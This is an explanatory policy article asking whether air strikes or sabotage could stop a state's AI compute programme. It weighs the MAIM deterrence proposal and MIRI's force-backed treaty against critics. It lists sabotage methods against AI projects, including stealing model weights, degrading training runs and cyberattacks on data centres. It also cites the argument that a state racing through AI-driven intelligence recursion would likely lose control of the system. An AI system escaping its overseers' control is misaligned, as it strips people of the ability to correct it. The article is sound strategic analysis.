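# Can Military Strikes Halt a Covert or Dispersed AI Compute Programme?

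## What AI compute is, and what halting a programme means

Artificial intelligence (AI) compute is the stock of specialised chips, with their power, cooling and networks, that developers use to train and run AI systems. Most of it is in data centres, the largest of which now use as much electricity as a city. Some strategists think a state could stop a rival's dangerous AI project by destroying its data centres, or by threatening to. Others think strikes would at most delay the project, and would drive it into hiding. There is some evidence to consider from air strikes on weapons programmes since the Second World War and from drone strikes on data centres in the Gulf in 2026.

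### The parts of an AI programme

Training an AI system means adjusting its model weights, the numbers that make up the finished system, through an enormous amount of arithmetic. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that a 2024 iPad Pro would need several hundred thousand years to train Grok 4, a large model from the American company xAI. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks the industry through satellite images, permits and company filings.) Developers therefore train models on clusters, which are sets of AI chips linked closely enough to work on one job. Once training ends, the same kinds of chip run the model for its users.

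The chips are mounted in racks. One common Nvidia rack is a little over two metres tall, holds 72 chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. Air cannot remove that much heat fast enough, so liquid coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and passes its heat to water. Large chillers or cooling towers outside the building then release the heat. Electricity comes from the grid, on-site gas turbines or both, with diesel generators as backup.

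Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the cost of a gigawatt of computing power at about $38 billion, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for land, buildings and utilities. Construction is fast by the standards of heavy industry. Most sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) were taking between one and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt.

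The rest of a programme is people and information. Researchers and engineers know how to design a model, prepare its data and keep a cluster of many thousands of chips running. Their software methods exist in code, in notes and in the memory of people who have seen training runs fail, and the model's weights are stored as a file.

A bomb can destroy chips, buildings, power equipment and cooling plant. It can also kill staff, although researchers seldom work beside the machines they use. It destroys software and weights only if it destroys every copy, and copies are easy to store. A trillion weights at one byte each fill one terabyte, which fits on a laptop. Developers also save the weights at intervals during training, so a run cut short in one place can resume in another if enough chips remain. Weights are useless without chips, but running one copy of a model takes far fewer chips than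 training it, so a strike after training has ended can prevent much less.

### How large the sites are

Chip counts alone mislead, because a new chip does several times the work of an old one. Analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The conversion compares peak speeds in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in AI work:

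H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of each chip ÷ 1.979 × 10¹⁵)

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives the example of Google's TPUv7 chip, which performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is based on chip specifications, and real performance can be lower.

The figures for the five largest sites below are Epoch AI's from late November 2026. The Chinese site is included for comparison, and its figures, from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, date from earlier that month. "IT power" is the capacity of the computing hardware alone; the whole facility's capacity is 20 to 50 per cent higher.

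| Site | Owner | IT power (megawatts) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 170 | 81,000 |

Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* takes chip numbers for the Colossus 2 data centre from its owner's stock-market filing and matches them to satellite images. A first cluster of about 110,000 Nvidia processors was running by October 2025, eight months after land clearing began. A second 110,000 followed by April 2026 and at least 220,000 more by June, for a total of at least 440,000. Stargate Abilene's hardware included 302,400 Nvidia B300 chips at the start of November, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers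 updates*. China may have a site in the same class. *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) relays an unconfirmed report that the Chinese developer Z.ai has finished a one-gigawatt centre using only domestic chips and has switched part of it on.

Any such list soon goes out of date. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that systems of more than 10,000 chips were rare in 2019, and that by 2024 companies were installing systems more than ten times that size. By Epoch AI's count, the record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, the biggest project in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

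Big sites hold only part of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI tracks 99 of them, with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, and estimates that its database covers 46 per cent of the AI compute deployed worldwide, with an uncertainty range of 30 to 79 per cent. The database is most likely to miss centres below 100 megawatts. Ownership is more concentrated than location. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

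A leading developer does not depend on one site. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, nearly all of them rented, and that it split its compute roughly evenly between research and serving users over that year. The largest site in the world then held about 470,000 H100-equivalents. If OpenAI had occupied that entire site and lost it overnight, it would have kept nearly three-quarters of its compute.

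### Halting, delaying and deterring

An attack delays a programme if it adds to the time the programme needs to reach its goal, and halts it if it ends the programme or holds it back for as long as the attacker needs. Let D be the extra time the programme needs because of the attack, and N the time for which the attacker needs it held back. The attack halts the programme if D is at least as long as N. For example, a nine-month delay is enough for a government that needs eight months to conclude a treaty. If a government can never tolerate the rival's system, N has no finite value, and an attack only delays the programme unless the rival gives it up.

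Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, doubling about every six months. A developer growing at that pace that lost half its chips would regain its old level in about six months if it could still buy chips and nobody struck again, though neither can be assumed in a war.

Specialists use the term "reconstitution" for rebuilding a programme from whatever people, knowledge, material and equipment survived. Repeated attacks can turn a series of delays into a halt, but the attacker must keep watching and bombing for the whole period N.

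Deterrence aims to change a rival's decision without destroying its equipment, and it succeeds if the rival holds back and no strike takes place. The best-known proposal of this kind is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a regime in which states would sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. A threat may deter even if the strike would only delay the programme, since few owners would lightly risk a site like Colossus 2, which had cost an estimated $35.8 billion by August 2026. But a rival that expects to hide, disperse or rebuild has less to fear. If deterrence fails, the remaining option is a preventive strike, an attack meant to stop a capability before it exists rather than to answer an imminent attack.

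### Four kinds of target

The difficulty of the attacker's task depends mostly on whether the compute is concentrated or dispersed and whether its locations are known or hidden. A dispersed programme is spread over so many sites that losing a few does not stop it. These two distinctions give four cases, each with a rough example in the older bombing campaigns.

| | Locations known | Locations hidden |
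|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | Few targets, all on the map. Iraq's Osirak reactor, 1981 | Few targets, but the attacker must find them first. Syria's reactor, until its discovery before the 2007 strike |
| Dispersed | Many targets, which call for a long campaign. Much of the German aircraft industry, 1944 | Many targets, and no way to tell how many remain. Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 war |

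Today's largest American data centres are concentrated and visible. A very large site is hard to keep secret because its cooling equipment can be seen from above. Dispersal is also difficult, because the scattered clusters must still work on one model by exchanging updates over a network, which engineers call distributed training. A programme can change its arrangement over time, and sceptics worry most that a first strike on concentrated, visible sites would lead it to disperse and hide whatever survived.

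A programme also counts as covert if its sites are in plain view but their purpose is secret. Epoch AI can use satellite images and permits to estimate a site's IT power to within a factor of 1.4 about four times in five, but these sources do not show which jobs the chips are running. One data centre can run many workloads in parallel or serve several tenants, and the rental contracts are often secret. An attacker might therefore locate every large data centre and still not know which of them holds the dangerous project.

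### The nuclear precedents

Most of the historical evidence comes from attempts to stop nuclear weapons programmes. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009) calls the scarcity of fissile material the main constraint on building a bomb. A state can obtain this material in two ways.

One route to a nuclear weapon is to enrich uranium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope (variant of the element) that a weapon needs; the rest is almost all uranium-238. Enrichment plants raise the share of uranium-235, usually with rows of fast-spinning centrifuges, to between 3.5 and 5 per cent for a typical power reactor and to 90 per cent or more for weapons. This step is the main barrier on the uranium route, because the two isotopes have nearly identical properties and are difficult and expensive to separate. A plant built to make reactor fuel can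 be reconfigured to make weapons material, so observers cannot tell what its owner intends from the building alone.

The alternative is plutonium, which hardly occurs in nature. Inside a reactor, uranium-238 captures neutrons and turns into plutonium-239 through a series of reactions. Carnegie Endowment's *A Plutonium Primer* (2004) describes the next step, reprocessing, in which operators dissolve the spent fuel rods in nitric acid and separate the plutonium from the uranium and the waste. The chemistry is easier than enrichment because it separates different elements, but the fuel is so radioactive that the work requires heavy shielding and remote handling. The plutonium route therefore needs a reactor and a reprocessing plant, both large and fixed, whereas centrifuges are small machines used in great numbers, which a state can install in more than one place.

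A set of model weights resembles a store of enriched uranium in that both can survive the destruction of the facility that made them. But uranium cannot be copied as weights can. A state that loses its uranium has to make more, and an inspector can weigh what it has.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna does that weighing. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must sign a Comprehensive Safeguards Agreement and declare what nuclear material they hold, how much and where. Inspectors then verify the declaration. The IAEA's *Verification and other safeguards activities* likens the core of this work to a bank audit. Inspectors compare a plant's books with the state's reports and check that the material is there. They also compare the plant with its declared design and take environmental samples, in which traces of plutonium or highly enriched uranium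 can reveal undeclared work. Between visits, seals and cameras monitor the material to preserve what inspectors call continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of the declared material's location and quantity.

An audit of declared material can miss a plant that the state never declared, which matters for several of the bombing cases. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Basics*, the agency has enough information and access to give credible assurance that nothing undeclared exists only where a state has also brought into force a further agreement, the Additional Protocol. Expelling inspectors also breaks the record. After North Korea did so in 2009, outsiders had to rely on satellite images, airborne traces and seismic data, according to Georgia Tech's *This travel case holds a toolkit containing equipment for inspecting nuclear facilities*. Inspectors who return after such a break can count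 what they find but cannot be sure what was removed in the meantime. AI chips have no comparable inspectorate, and this sort of accounting would not work for model weights anyway, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

### Five questions for every case

Five questions make it possible to compare a reactor, an aircraft factory and a data centre.

1. Does the attacker know where the targets are? The answer has to cover purpose as well as location, and it has to cover the sites that nobody has reported. An attacker who knows of half the sites can destroy half the programme at best.

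2. Is there a bottleneck, meaning a component or plant that the programme cannot do without and cannot soon replace? If there is, a few strikes may be enough. If every part has a substitute, the attacker must destroy most of the programme to stop it.

3. Can an attack physically destroy it? A reactor above ground is within reach of ordinary bombs and a hall deep under a mountain may not be. Knowledge and copied files survive in either case.

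4. Is replacement slower than renewed attack? If rebuilding takes a year and the attacker can find and hit the new plant within six months, the programme stays down. With the two figures reversed, it spends half of each year at work.

5. Can anyone check afterwards? Damage assessment, the attacker's estimate of what a strike destroyed, often rests on pictures from above. A picture shows a collapsed roof and leaves open whether the chips or the uranium were still under it. An attacker without inspectors on the ground may not know whether to strike again, or where.

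## The case that strikes can stop an AI programme

Some supporters of this view want rival powers to threaten sabotage to deter one another from racing for AI dominance. Others want an international agreement that bans the most dangerous AI work, with force used against any state that continues it. Neither group wants to begin with bombing, and both hope the threat will make it unnecessary.

### Deterrence between rivals

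*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) introduced the idea of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares to attack first. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research group. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI when they wrote the paper.

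The argument starts from superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If only one state had such a system, it could speed up all of its weapons research. It might find a way to track nuclear submarines, or build missile defences good enough to neutralise an enemy's nuclear deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues write that, at worst, the state would gain a "strategic monopoly" and could do as it liked with its rivals.

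"Superintelligence Strategy" describes "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research on their own and design their successors, as the most worrying way a state could quickly gain such a lead. It gives the example of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, copied 10,000 times. Even if research ran only ten times faster than it does today, a decade of progress would take a year. The paper also argues that a state running this process at full speed would probably lose control of the result. Other states would therefore be in danger whether or not the owner kept control, and a promise of peaceful intentions would not reassure them.

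The second premise is that a project of this kind needs large, costly and visible sites. In the podcast *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks says nobody could secretly build a trillion-dollar data centre in the desert, because satellites would detect it and people would notice that several hundred top researchers had gone missing. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that powerful states could also block the supply chains for the best AI hardware for months or years.

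Third, attack is easier than defence, because the owner has to guard against every form of attack at once and the attacker needs only one to work. Hendrycks and colleagues write that no existing defence can protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles, and they consider burying one slow and extremely expensive. Even if the site were buried, a rival could still recruit or blackmail its staff, hack its software, or threaten something unrelated to AI.

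From these premises they conclude that states will sabotage a rival's bid for dominance, and that a state which expects this will not make the bid. A simple calculation shows how much the threat has to accomplish. Suppose a state would gain V from a finished project, must spend C on it, and expects rivals to disable it with probability q. The project is worth starting only if

(1 − q) × V > C

If a successful AI programme is worth ten times what a state gives up to pursue it, the state is better off holding back only if it thinks rivals have more than a 90% chance of stopping it. The risk of losing control of the AI strengthens deterrence because it makes even a finished project worth less. A leader who thinks victory would be worth almost anything is much harder to deter.

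*Superintelligence Strategy* presents MAIM as a description of the position AI superpowers are already in. Hendrycks was more cautious in the podcast, where he said he was describing where the world might be later and not claiming that China thought this way yet. The argument is therefore best read as a forecast of what governments will do once they take superintelligence seriously. One of its historical examples supports only part of that forecast, because the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but never attacked.

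### From espionage to air strikes

Hendrycks and colleagues set out the possible forms of interference as an escalation ladder, from the mildest to the most severe.

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Spying on developers' communications, devices and premises |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing model weights; secretly degrading training runs or making chips fail more often |
| Overt sabotage | Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants; deleting code |
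| Kinetic attack | Physical strikes on data centres or their power plants |
| Broader hostilities | Large attacks on many data centres; threats to assets unrelated to AI |

Their model for covert sabotage is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. They call kinetic attacks "likely unnecessary", and Hendrycks said in the podcast that a state could simply disable the power plant next to a data centre. This version of the case, which emphasises deterrence the most, therefore relies on bombs the least. The upper steps still matter, because a government that sealed its project against spies and hackers would leave its rivals no other option.

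The clearest trigger for action is an intelligence recursion, in which a huge fleet of AIs designs the next generation without human help. Hendrycks and Khoja think disruption would plainly be justified if this were happening in a rival state. They do not think every other limit has to be precise, since states can clarify in continuing talks what they would tolerate.

Such a threat could easily start the war it aims to prevent, so much of the proposal concerns keeping the standoff stable. States would tell each other the steps of the escalation ladder in advance, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the opening of a general war. They would improve their cyber weapons to have an alternative to missiles. They would build large data centres far from cities, as the nuclear powers did with missile silos. They would also stop chip smuggling, because deterrence works only on governments that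 weigh the consequences.

States could also reach an understanding that nobody will fortify data centres. The precedent is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that even a rumour of hardened sites could convince a rival that a bid for dominance had begun.

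Finally, states would need to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that runs consumer services. The threat of sabotage gives them leverage to demand inspections, and AI systems might one day carry these out, protecting a site's secrets by reporting only whether it complied. In time, joint verification could replace much of the espionage, and off-switches under joint control could replace some of the sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues don't intend the standoff to last for decades, and hope it will give way to a slow recursion under international supervision, with agreed shares in the benefits.

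### Force behind an agreement

Hendrycks and colleagues have little faith in a voluntary moratorium because they expect states to break any treaty that isn't backed by force. Some of the strongest supporters of a moratorium agree, and their proposals provide for the use of force.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the best-known statement of this case in a TIME article published on 29 March 2023. He was responding to an open letter that asked laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for six months, which he considered far too little. He expects that a superhuman AI built under anything like present conditions would kill everyone on Earth, so he called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armed forces. Under his proposal, states would shut down all large computing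 clusters, track every AI chip sold and cap training compute, lowering the cap as training methods improved.

Yudkowsky wrote that if intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, states should fear a war less than a breach of the moratorium and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". That sentence made the article notorious. He added that nuclear-armed allies should accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to prevent large training runs.

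Some readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes. In a note two days later, Yudkowsky replied that he meant conventional attacks, carried out even if the target's owner threatened nuclear retaliation, and that he still supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first. He conceded that most treaties bind only their signatories, and that it would be extraordinary for an alliance to announce that it was ready to bomb outsiders. He cited Israel's destruction of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 as a precedent. He also wanted the alliance to state its intentions well in advance, so that no government would build a cluster thinking the others were bluffing.

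Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares repeated the warning in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The book's website has a model treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which would deny AI chips to countries that do not join. Its *Article XII* bases the use of force on the right of self-defence in the United Nations Charter and states that self-defence may require pre-emptive action.

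*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from MIRI's governance team, sets out a fuller version. The United States and China would lead a coalition and hold the first two seats on its Executive Council. The coalition would limit the number of arithmetic steps in a training run, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and would approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the ban would cover models at or near the level of 2025.

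Any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. That threshold follows from the training limit of 10²⁴ operations. At their peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second and would need two years to reach the limit. Colossus 2, the largest data centre in the world, has enough raw speed to reach it in about eleven minutes.

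A state that suspected a violation could ask for an explanation, due within five days, or request an inspection. The inspected country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Council's decision. But the Council would decide by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to keep checking on each other through their own intelligence services.

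The draft would let a member state use force, under the name "Protective Actions", on "credible evidence" that anyone, inside or outside the agreement, was trying to build superintelligence or was about to try. These actions include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military attack on AI hardware. They must be necessary and proportionate and, except in an emergency, must come after measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The attacker would publish its targets and its conditions for stopping, and could not use the attack to annex territory or overthrow a government. Other members would agree not to retaliate. The Council would review the action, but the draft does not require its permission beforehand.

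A state that left the agreement could still be attacked if it later tried to build superintelligence. It would also have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters. Scher and colleagues say that deterrence is central to the plan. They cite Stuxnet, the 1998 bombing of Iraq and the 2025 strikes on Iran as precedents, but caution that a precedent shows only that states can take such action, not that it will work.

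### How much a strike would have to achieve

The two proposals require different results from an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that deterrence will hold off destabilising projects "for some years", until states can move to a verifiable system. Interference could serve that aim even if it failed to stop a determined rival, because it would slow the work, raise its cost and signal that worse would follow. A delay of several months might be enough if the attacker could repeat the attack and the rival then agreed to negotiate.

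MIRI's standard is much harder to meet. Scher and colleagues want to prevent superintelligence for as long as it takes to make it safe, potentially decades, and they hold that nobody can be allowed to build it even once. But a single strike might achieve more under their proposal. The coalition would control the chip supply and refuse to sell to the offender, so replacing a destroyed cluster could take far longer than in an open market.

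They acknowledge that their draft takes a risk by letting existing chips go on running existing models. A state that broke the agreement would have its hardware ready and might leave the others little time to respond. They estimate that the same state might need a decade or more to build what it needed if the world had dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them.

The proposals also use inspection differently. MAIM can begin with espionage alone and add inspectors later. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a MIRI research agenda, argue that such a standoff is stable only while states can observe and sabotage each other's projects. Security would have to keep terrorists out while still letting rival governments in. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high under mutual sabotage and low under a negotiated halt, though they are comparing a rival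 proposal with their own.

MIRI's agreement relies mainly on inspectors, who would monitor known sites from the start. A government that lost a dispute over one of these sites could shut it down before anyone attacked. Strikes would therefore fall mostly on hidden sites or on countries that refused inspection, where inspectors would have seen the least.

Both proposals need governments that would risk a war, possibly with a nuclear power, over a computing project. That is a political judgement. They also share four factual claims, which evidence can support or undermine:

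1. Building a dangerous AI will go on requiring a large cluster. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the arithmetic needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold every year. At that rate, a job for 100,000 chips today would need only about 400 in five years. Their draft restricts AI research partly for this reason, whereas MAIM includes no such ban.

2. Outsiders can find the cluster and work out its purpose before training ends.

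3. The owner cannot put the project out of reach, either by fortifying it or by spreading it over many small sites.

4. Replacing the lost chips, buildings and power supply takes longer than finding the new site and attacking again.

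## The case that strikes only buy time

Most sceptics accept that a missile can wreck a data centre, but they doubt that a government would know when to strike or would dare to strike a nuclear power. They also expect that a strike would only delay a programme. The main critiques come from researchers at MIRI, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and RAND, an American think tank. Hendrycks and Khoja answered several of these critiques in September 2025. The critics were writing about MAIM, but many of their points apply equally to MIRI's plan for an agreement backed by force.

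### Punishing an attack and preventing a project

Under mutual assured destruction, after which MAIM is named, each nuclear power keeps enough weapons safe from a surprise attack to destroy the attacker afterwards. Each can therefore deter a launch by making it suicidal, even if it cannot stop its rival from owning or launching nuclear weapons.

*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, lists seven conditions that nuclear deterrence depends on. The trigger for retaliation is clear, because nobody can mistake a nuclear attack for anything else. The victim sees the missiles coming and knows who fired them. Its own weapons will survive, and enough of them will reach their targets. The weapons do not launch themselves, and both sides understand all of this. Wildeford and Delaney think each condition fails, or may fail, for AI. For instance, rivals have no agreed point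 at which AI progress becomes an attack, and the owner of a ruined data centre can rebuild it or train its model somewhere else.

Mazarr goes further in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* and says that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War by making the first strike a standing policy. Peace during the Cold War depended on neither side being able to strike first and escape the consequences.

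Deterrence theorists distinguish between punishment and denial. Deterrence by punishment threatens a rival with harm that outweighs what it would gain from an act, even if the act succeeds. Deterrence by denial persuades the rival that the act will fail. Mutual assured destruction works by punishment, whereas sabotage of an AI project works by denial. The threat of nuclear retaliation can deter even if most of the missiles would miss, because losing a few cities is already far too much. The threat of sabotage deters a project's owner only to the extent that the owner expects the sabotage to succeed.

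Punishment can be added to the earlier condition for starting a project, where V is the gain from success, C the cost and q the chance that rivals stop it. If the owner also expects a punishment P with probability r, the project is worth starting only if

(1 − q) × V > C + r × P

In the earlier example, where success was worth ten times the cost, rivals needed more than a 90% chance of stopping the project. If the expected punishment, r × P, is four times the cost, they need only a little over 50%. An attacker who doubts that sabotage will work therefore has a reason to threaten more than data centres.

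In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), part of a series in which MIRI staff speak only for themselves, David Abecassis expects sabotage to delay a project without stopping it. He considers this a serious danger because the threat of delay seems to him too weak to deter a state that might gain world dominance. Other states would then have to threaten wider hostilities, with a much greater risk that the fighting gets out of control.

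Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM never depended on retaliation. They compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, and call the parallel with mutual assured destruction a teaching device. They add that a saboteur does not need to be identified, because the risk of sabotage can deter regardless of who is behind it. This answers part of the list, since a state can ruin a training run without having a protected arsenal or revealing its identity. But a threat of sabotage works only if the sabotage would succeed, and the comparison with Iran is limited because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Anonymity would also undermine their hope of using early, mild attacks to warn a rival that it has crossed a line, because a warning is clearer if the rival knows who sent it.

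### Seeing a rival's progress

A preventive attacker needs to know how far the other side has got. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold doubts that either the United States or China could find this out reliably. American analysts, he writes, might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was racing for superintelligence when it was actually preparing a national cloud service. Or they might miss a powerful new model design and do nothing until it was too late.

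He gives several reasons to expect such errors. Spies can count chips and data centres, but progress also depends on algorithms, which satellites can't see. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American policymakers in January 2025 with R1, a model that needed much less infrastructure than its American rivals. At least a dozen American laboratories are working on advanced models, some of them at several sites. A state might also spread false reports that its work was going badly. The spying itself could cause a crisis, because an agent who checks a rival's progress can also steal the means to catch up.

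The DeepSeek example is good evidence that a chip count can mislead an observer about the quality of the software, but it offers little evidence about whether a state could conceal a large project, because DeepSeek released its model openly.

Uncertainty is especially dangerous if leaders think the stakes are extreme. Suppose a government believes that domination by a rival would be ten times as bad as the war an attack would bring, and that the attack would succeed. On a simple calculation of expected losses, it should attack whenever it puts the chance of imminent domination above 10%. At that threshold, nine attacks in ten would hit a project that posed no such threat. Each side can work out that the other has this incentive, and Arnold fears a spiral in which both want to move first. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), RAND's response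 to the original proposal, warns of the same danger in a passage that Mazarr quotes, calling it a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race for superintelligence, which would frighten states into early or mistaken attacks even if no one had proposed MAIM. Their proposal should reduce the danger by adding talks, agreed steps of escalation and inspections. This is a reasonable defence against the charge that MAIM makes matters worse, but it does not help an attacker who cannot tell which data centre to hit.

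The inspections are also hard to start. MIRI's essay calls it circular to demand them under threat of attack, because a state needs something like inspection before it can credibly threaten to respond to a forbidden project. Abecassis sees one way out, which is to threaten assets with no clear link to dangerous AI, but he considers that close to blackmail.

Espionage is the more promising way out of the circle. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that security at most AI laboratories is lax, so a capable intelligence service can already learn a great deal. Arnold agrees about Western laboratories but thinks Chinese ones are probably much harder to infiltrate. If he is right, China could watch an American project more closely than the United States could watch a Chinese one, and a regime of mutual threats would favour China.

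### Too early or too late

Even an attacker with good intelligence has to decide when to strike. Hendrycks and his co-authors would treat an intelligence recursion, or fully automated AI research, as the clearest reason to act. Abecassis argues in MIRI's essay that this is about the last point at which a state could react. Nuclear specialists use "breakout" to mean the time a country needs to turn permitted activities into a weapon. In AI, the step from permitted to forbidden work might be very short, because a model that excels at writing software is already close to one that can do AI research.

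The point at which AI research becomes automated is also hard to identify. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they keep improving a model after its main training, partly by giving it better tools. Automated research therefore arrives gradually, and a government could use what strategists call salami slicing, moving towards it in steps that are each too small to justify a war.

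An earlier strike would have the opposite problem of coming before evidence of danger existed. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, doubts that a state could define reliable signs that a rival was nearing a tipping point, or even describe the future system it wanted to forbid. Mazarr finds it hard to imagine intelligence good enough to justify starting a war. He adds that a state that reached superintelligence before being attacked could block the attack.

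In their reply, Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections have a recursion taking months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave plenty of time to disrupt it. Abecassis thinks a much faster recursion is plausible, and nobody has observed a complete one. Even a recursion that takes months may leave little time for a strike. Suppose it takes six months, foreign intelligence needs three to detect and confirm it, and warnings and milder sabotage take two more. The attacker then has one month left for the strike, and no time for a second attempt if the first fails.

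They also argue that deterrence can work without a precise red line. American generals have suggested that they might answer a destructive enough cyberattack on vital infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems willing to test the threshold. This is a good argument about threats, because a cautious government may stay well back from a line it cannot see. It is less helpful once the threat has failed and a government must decide whether to strike. A country whose power grid is attacked at least knows that something has happened, but a government considering a strike on a rival's AI programme must judge whether this month's model is more dangerous than last month's.

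Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in large data centres. Outsiders can monitor both more easily than they can judge a model's abilities. But states would have to forbid projects before anyone knew they were dangerous, and give up some of the benefits of advanced AI. He objects to a late trigger more than to the use of force, and he helped write MIRI's draft agreement, which provides for force.

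Mazarr doubts that there will be a decisive moment. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others, and thinks many of its advantages would probably take years to become tangible. Wildeford and Delaney make the related point that the gap between the leading countries is narrow, at about six months by their estimate when they wrote. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could turn a lead of months into an enormous one. Evidence from past bombing can't settle this dispute, because it is about the future of AI.

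### Threatening a nuclear power

A threat must be both well timed and believable. Wildeford and Delaney argue that a nuclear-armed target could deter an attack on its data centres. They cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike on American soil would be even more provocative. China's leaders might therefore choose to risk American domination rather than nuclear war.

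A Chinese long-range missile strike meant only for a data centre could look like the start of a nuclear war. Delaney noted in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* (December 2025) that China's long-range missiles do not seem to allow a strike that Washington would know was non-nuclear.

Mazarr and his RAND colleagues hold that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. How much this weakens the case for strikes depends on their aim. Destroying a country's whole stock of AI compute would require hitting at least that many sites. Interrupting one training run could take far fewer, provided the attacker knew where the run was and the owner could not move it.

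Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a bid for total dominance is the real aggression and sabotaging it would be self-defence. Ideas of what is normal can change; mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also stress that states would begin with methods they already use. Even in quiet times, intelligence services spy on foreign technology and military hackers prepare attacks on it.

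That argument is convincing for espionage and limited sabotage, but much less so for air strikes. If a vague nuclear threat has protected the American power grid from cyberattack, as in the argument's own example of ambiguous deterrence, the same threat may protect a data centre or the power plant beside it. The closest precedent is also discouraging, since the United States held back from attacking China's nuclear programme even before China had a bomb.

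A government might still take the risk if it were convinced that it was about to lose everything. According to a RAND paper quoted in the newsletter Import AI, preventive attack is most likely if leaders expect AI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they think the changes will be rapid and the first mover's lead will last. Neither Washington nor Beijing seemed to think this way when Mazarr wrote, but Hendrycks and Khoja expect security analysts in both countries to adopt this view. One alarming demonstration could change such beliefs quickly.

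Delaney tried to put numbers on the whole chain, taking the case of an American lead and a Chinese attack:

| Step | His estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless | 70% |
| If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying these gives about 25%. The first two alone give 42%, so on his figures a six-month delay is more likely than a delay followed by American restraint. The estimates are one analyst's judgements and do not come from a model or data. He offers them as a start on a question that he thinks needs much more work.

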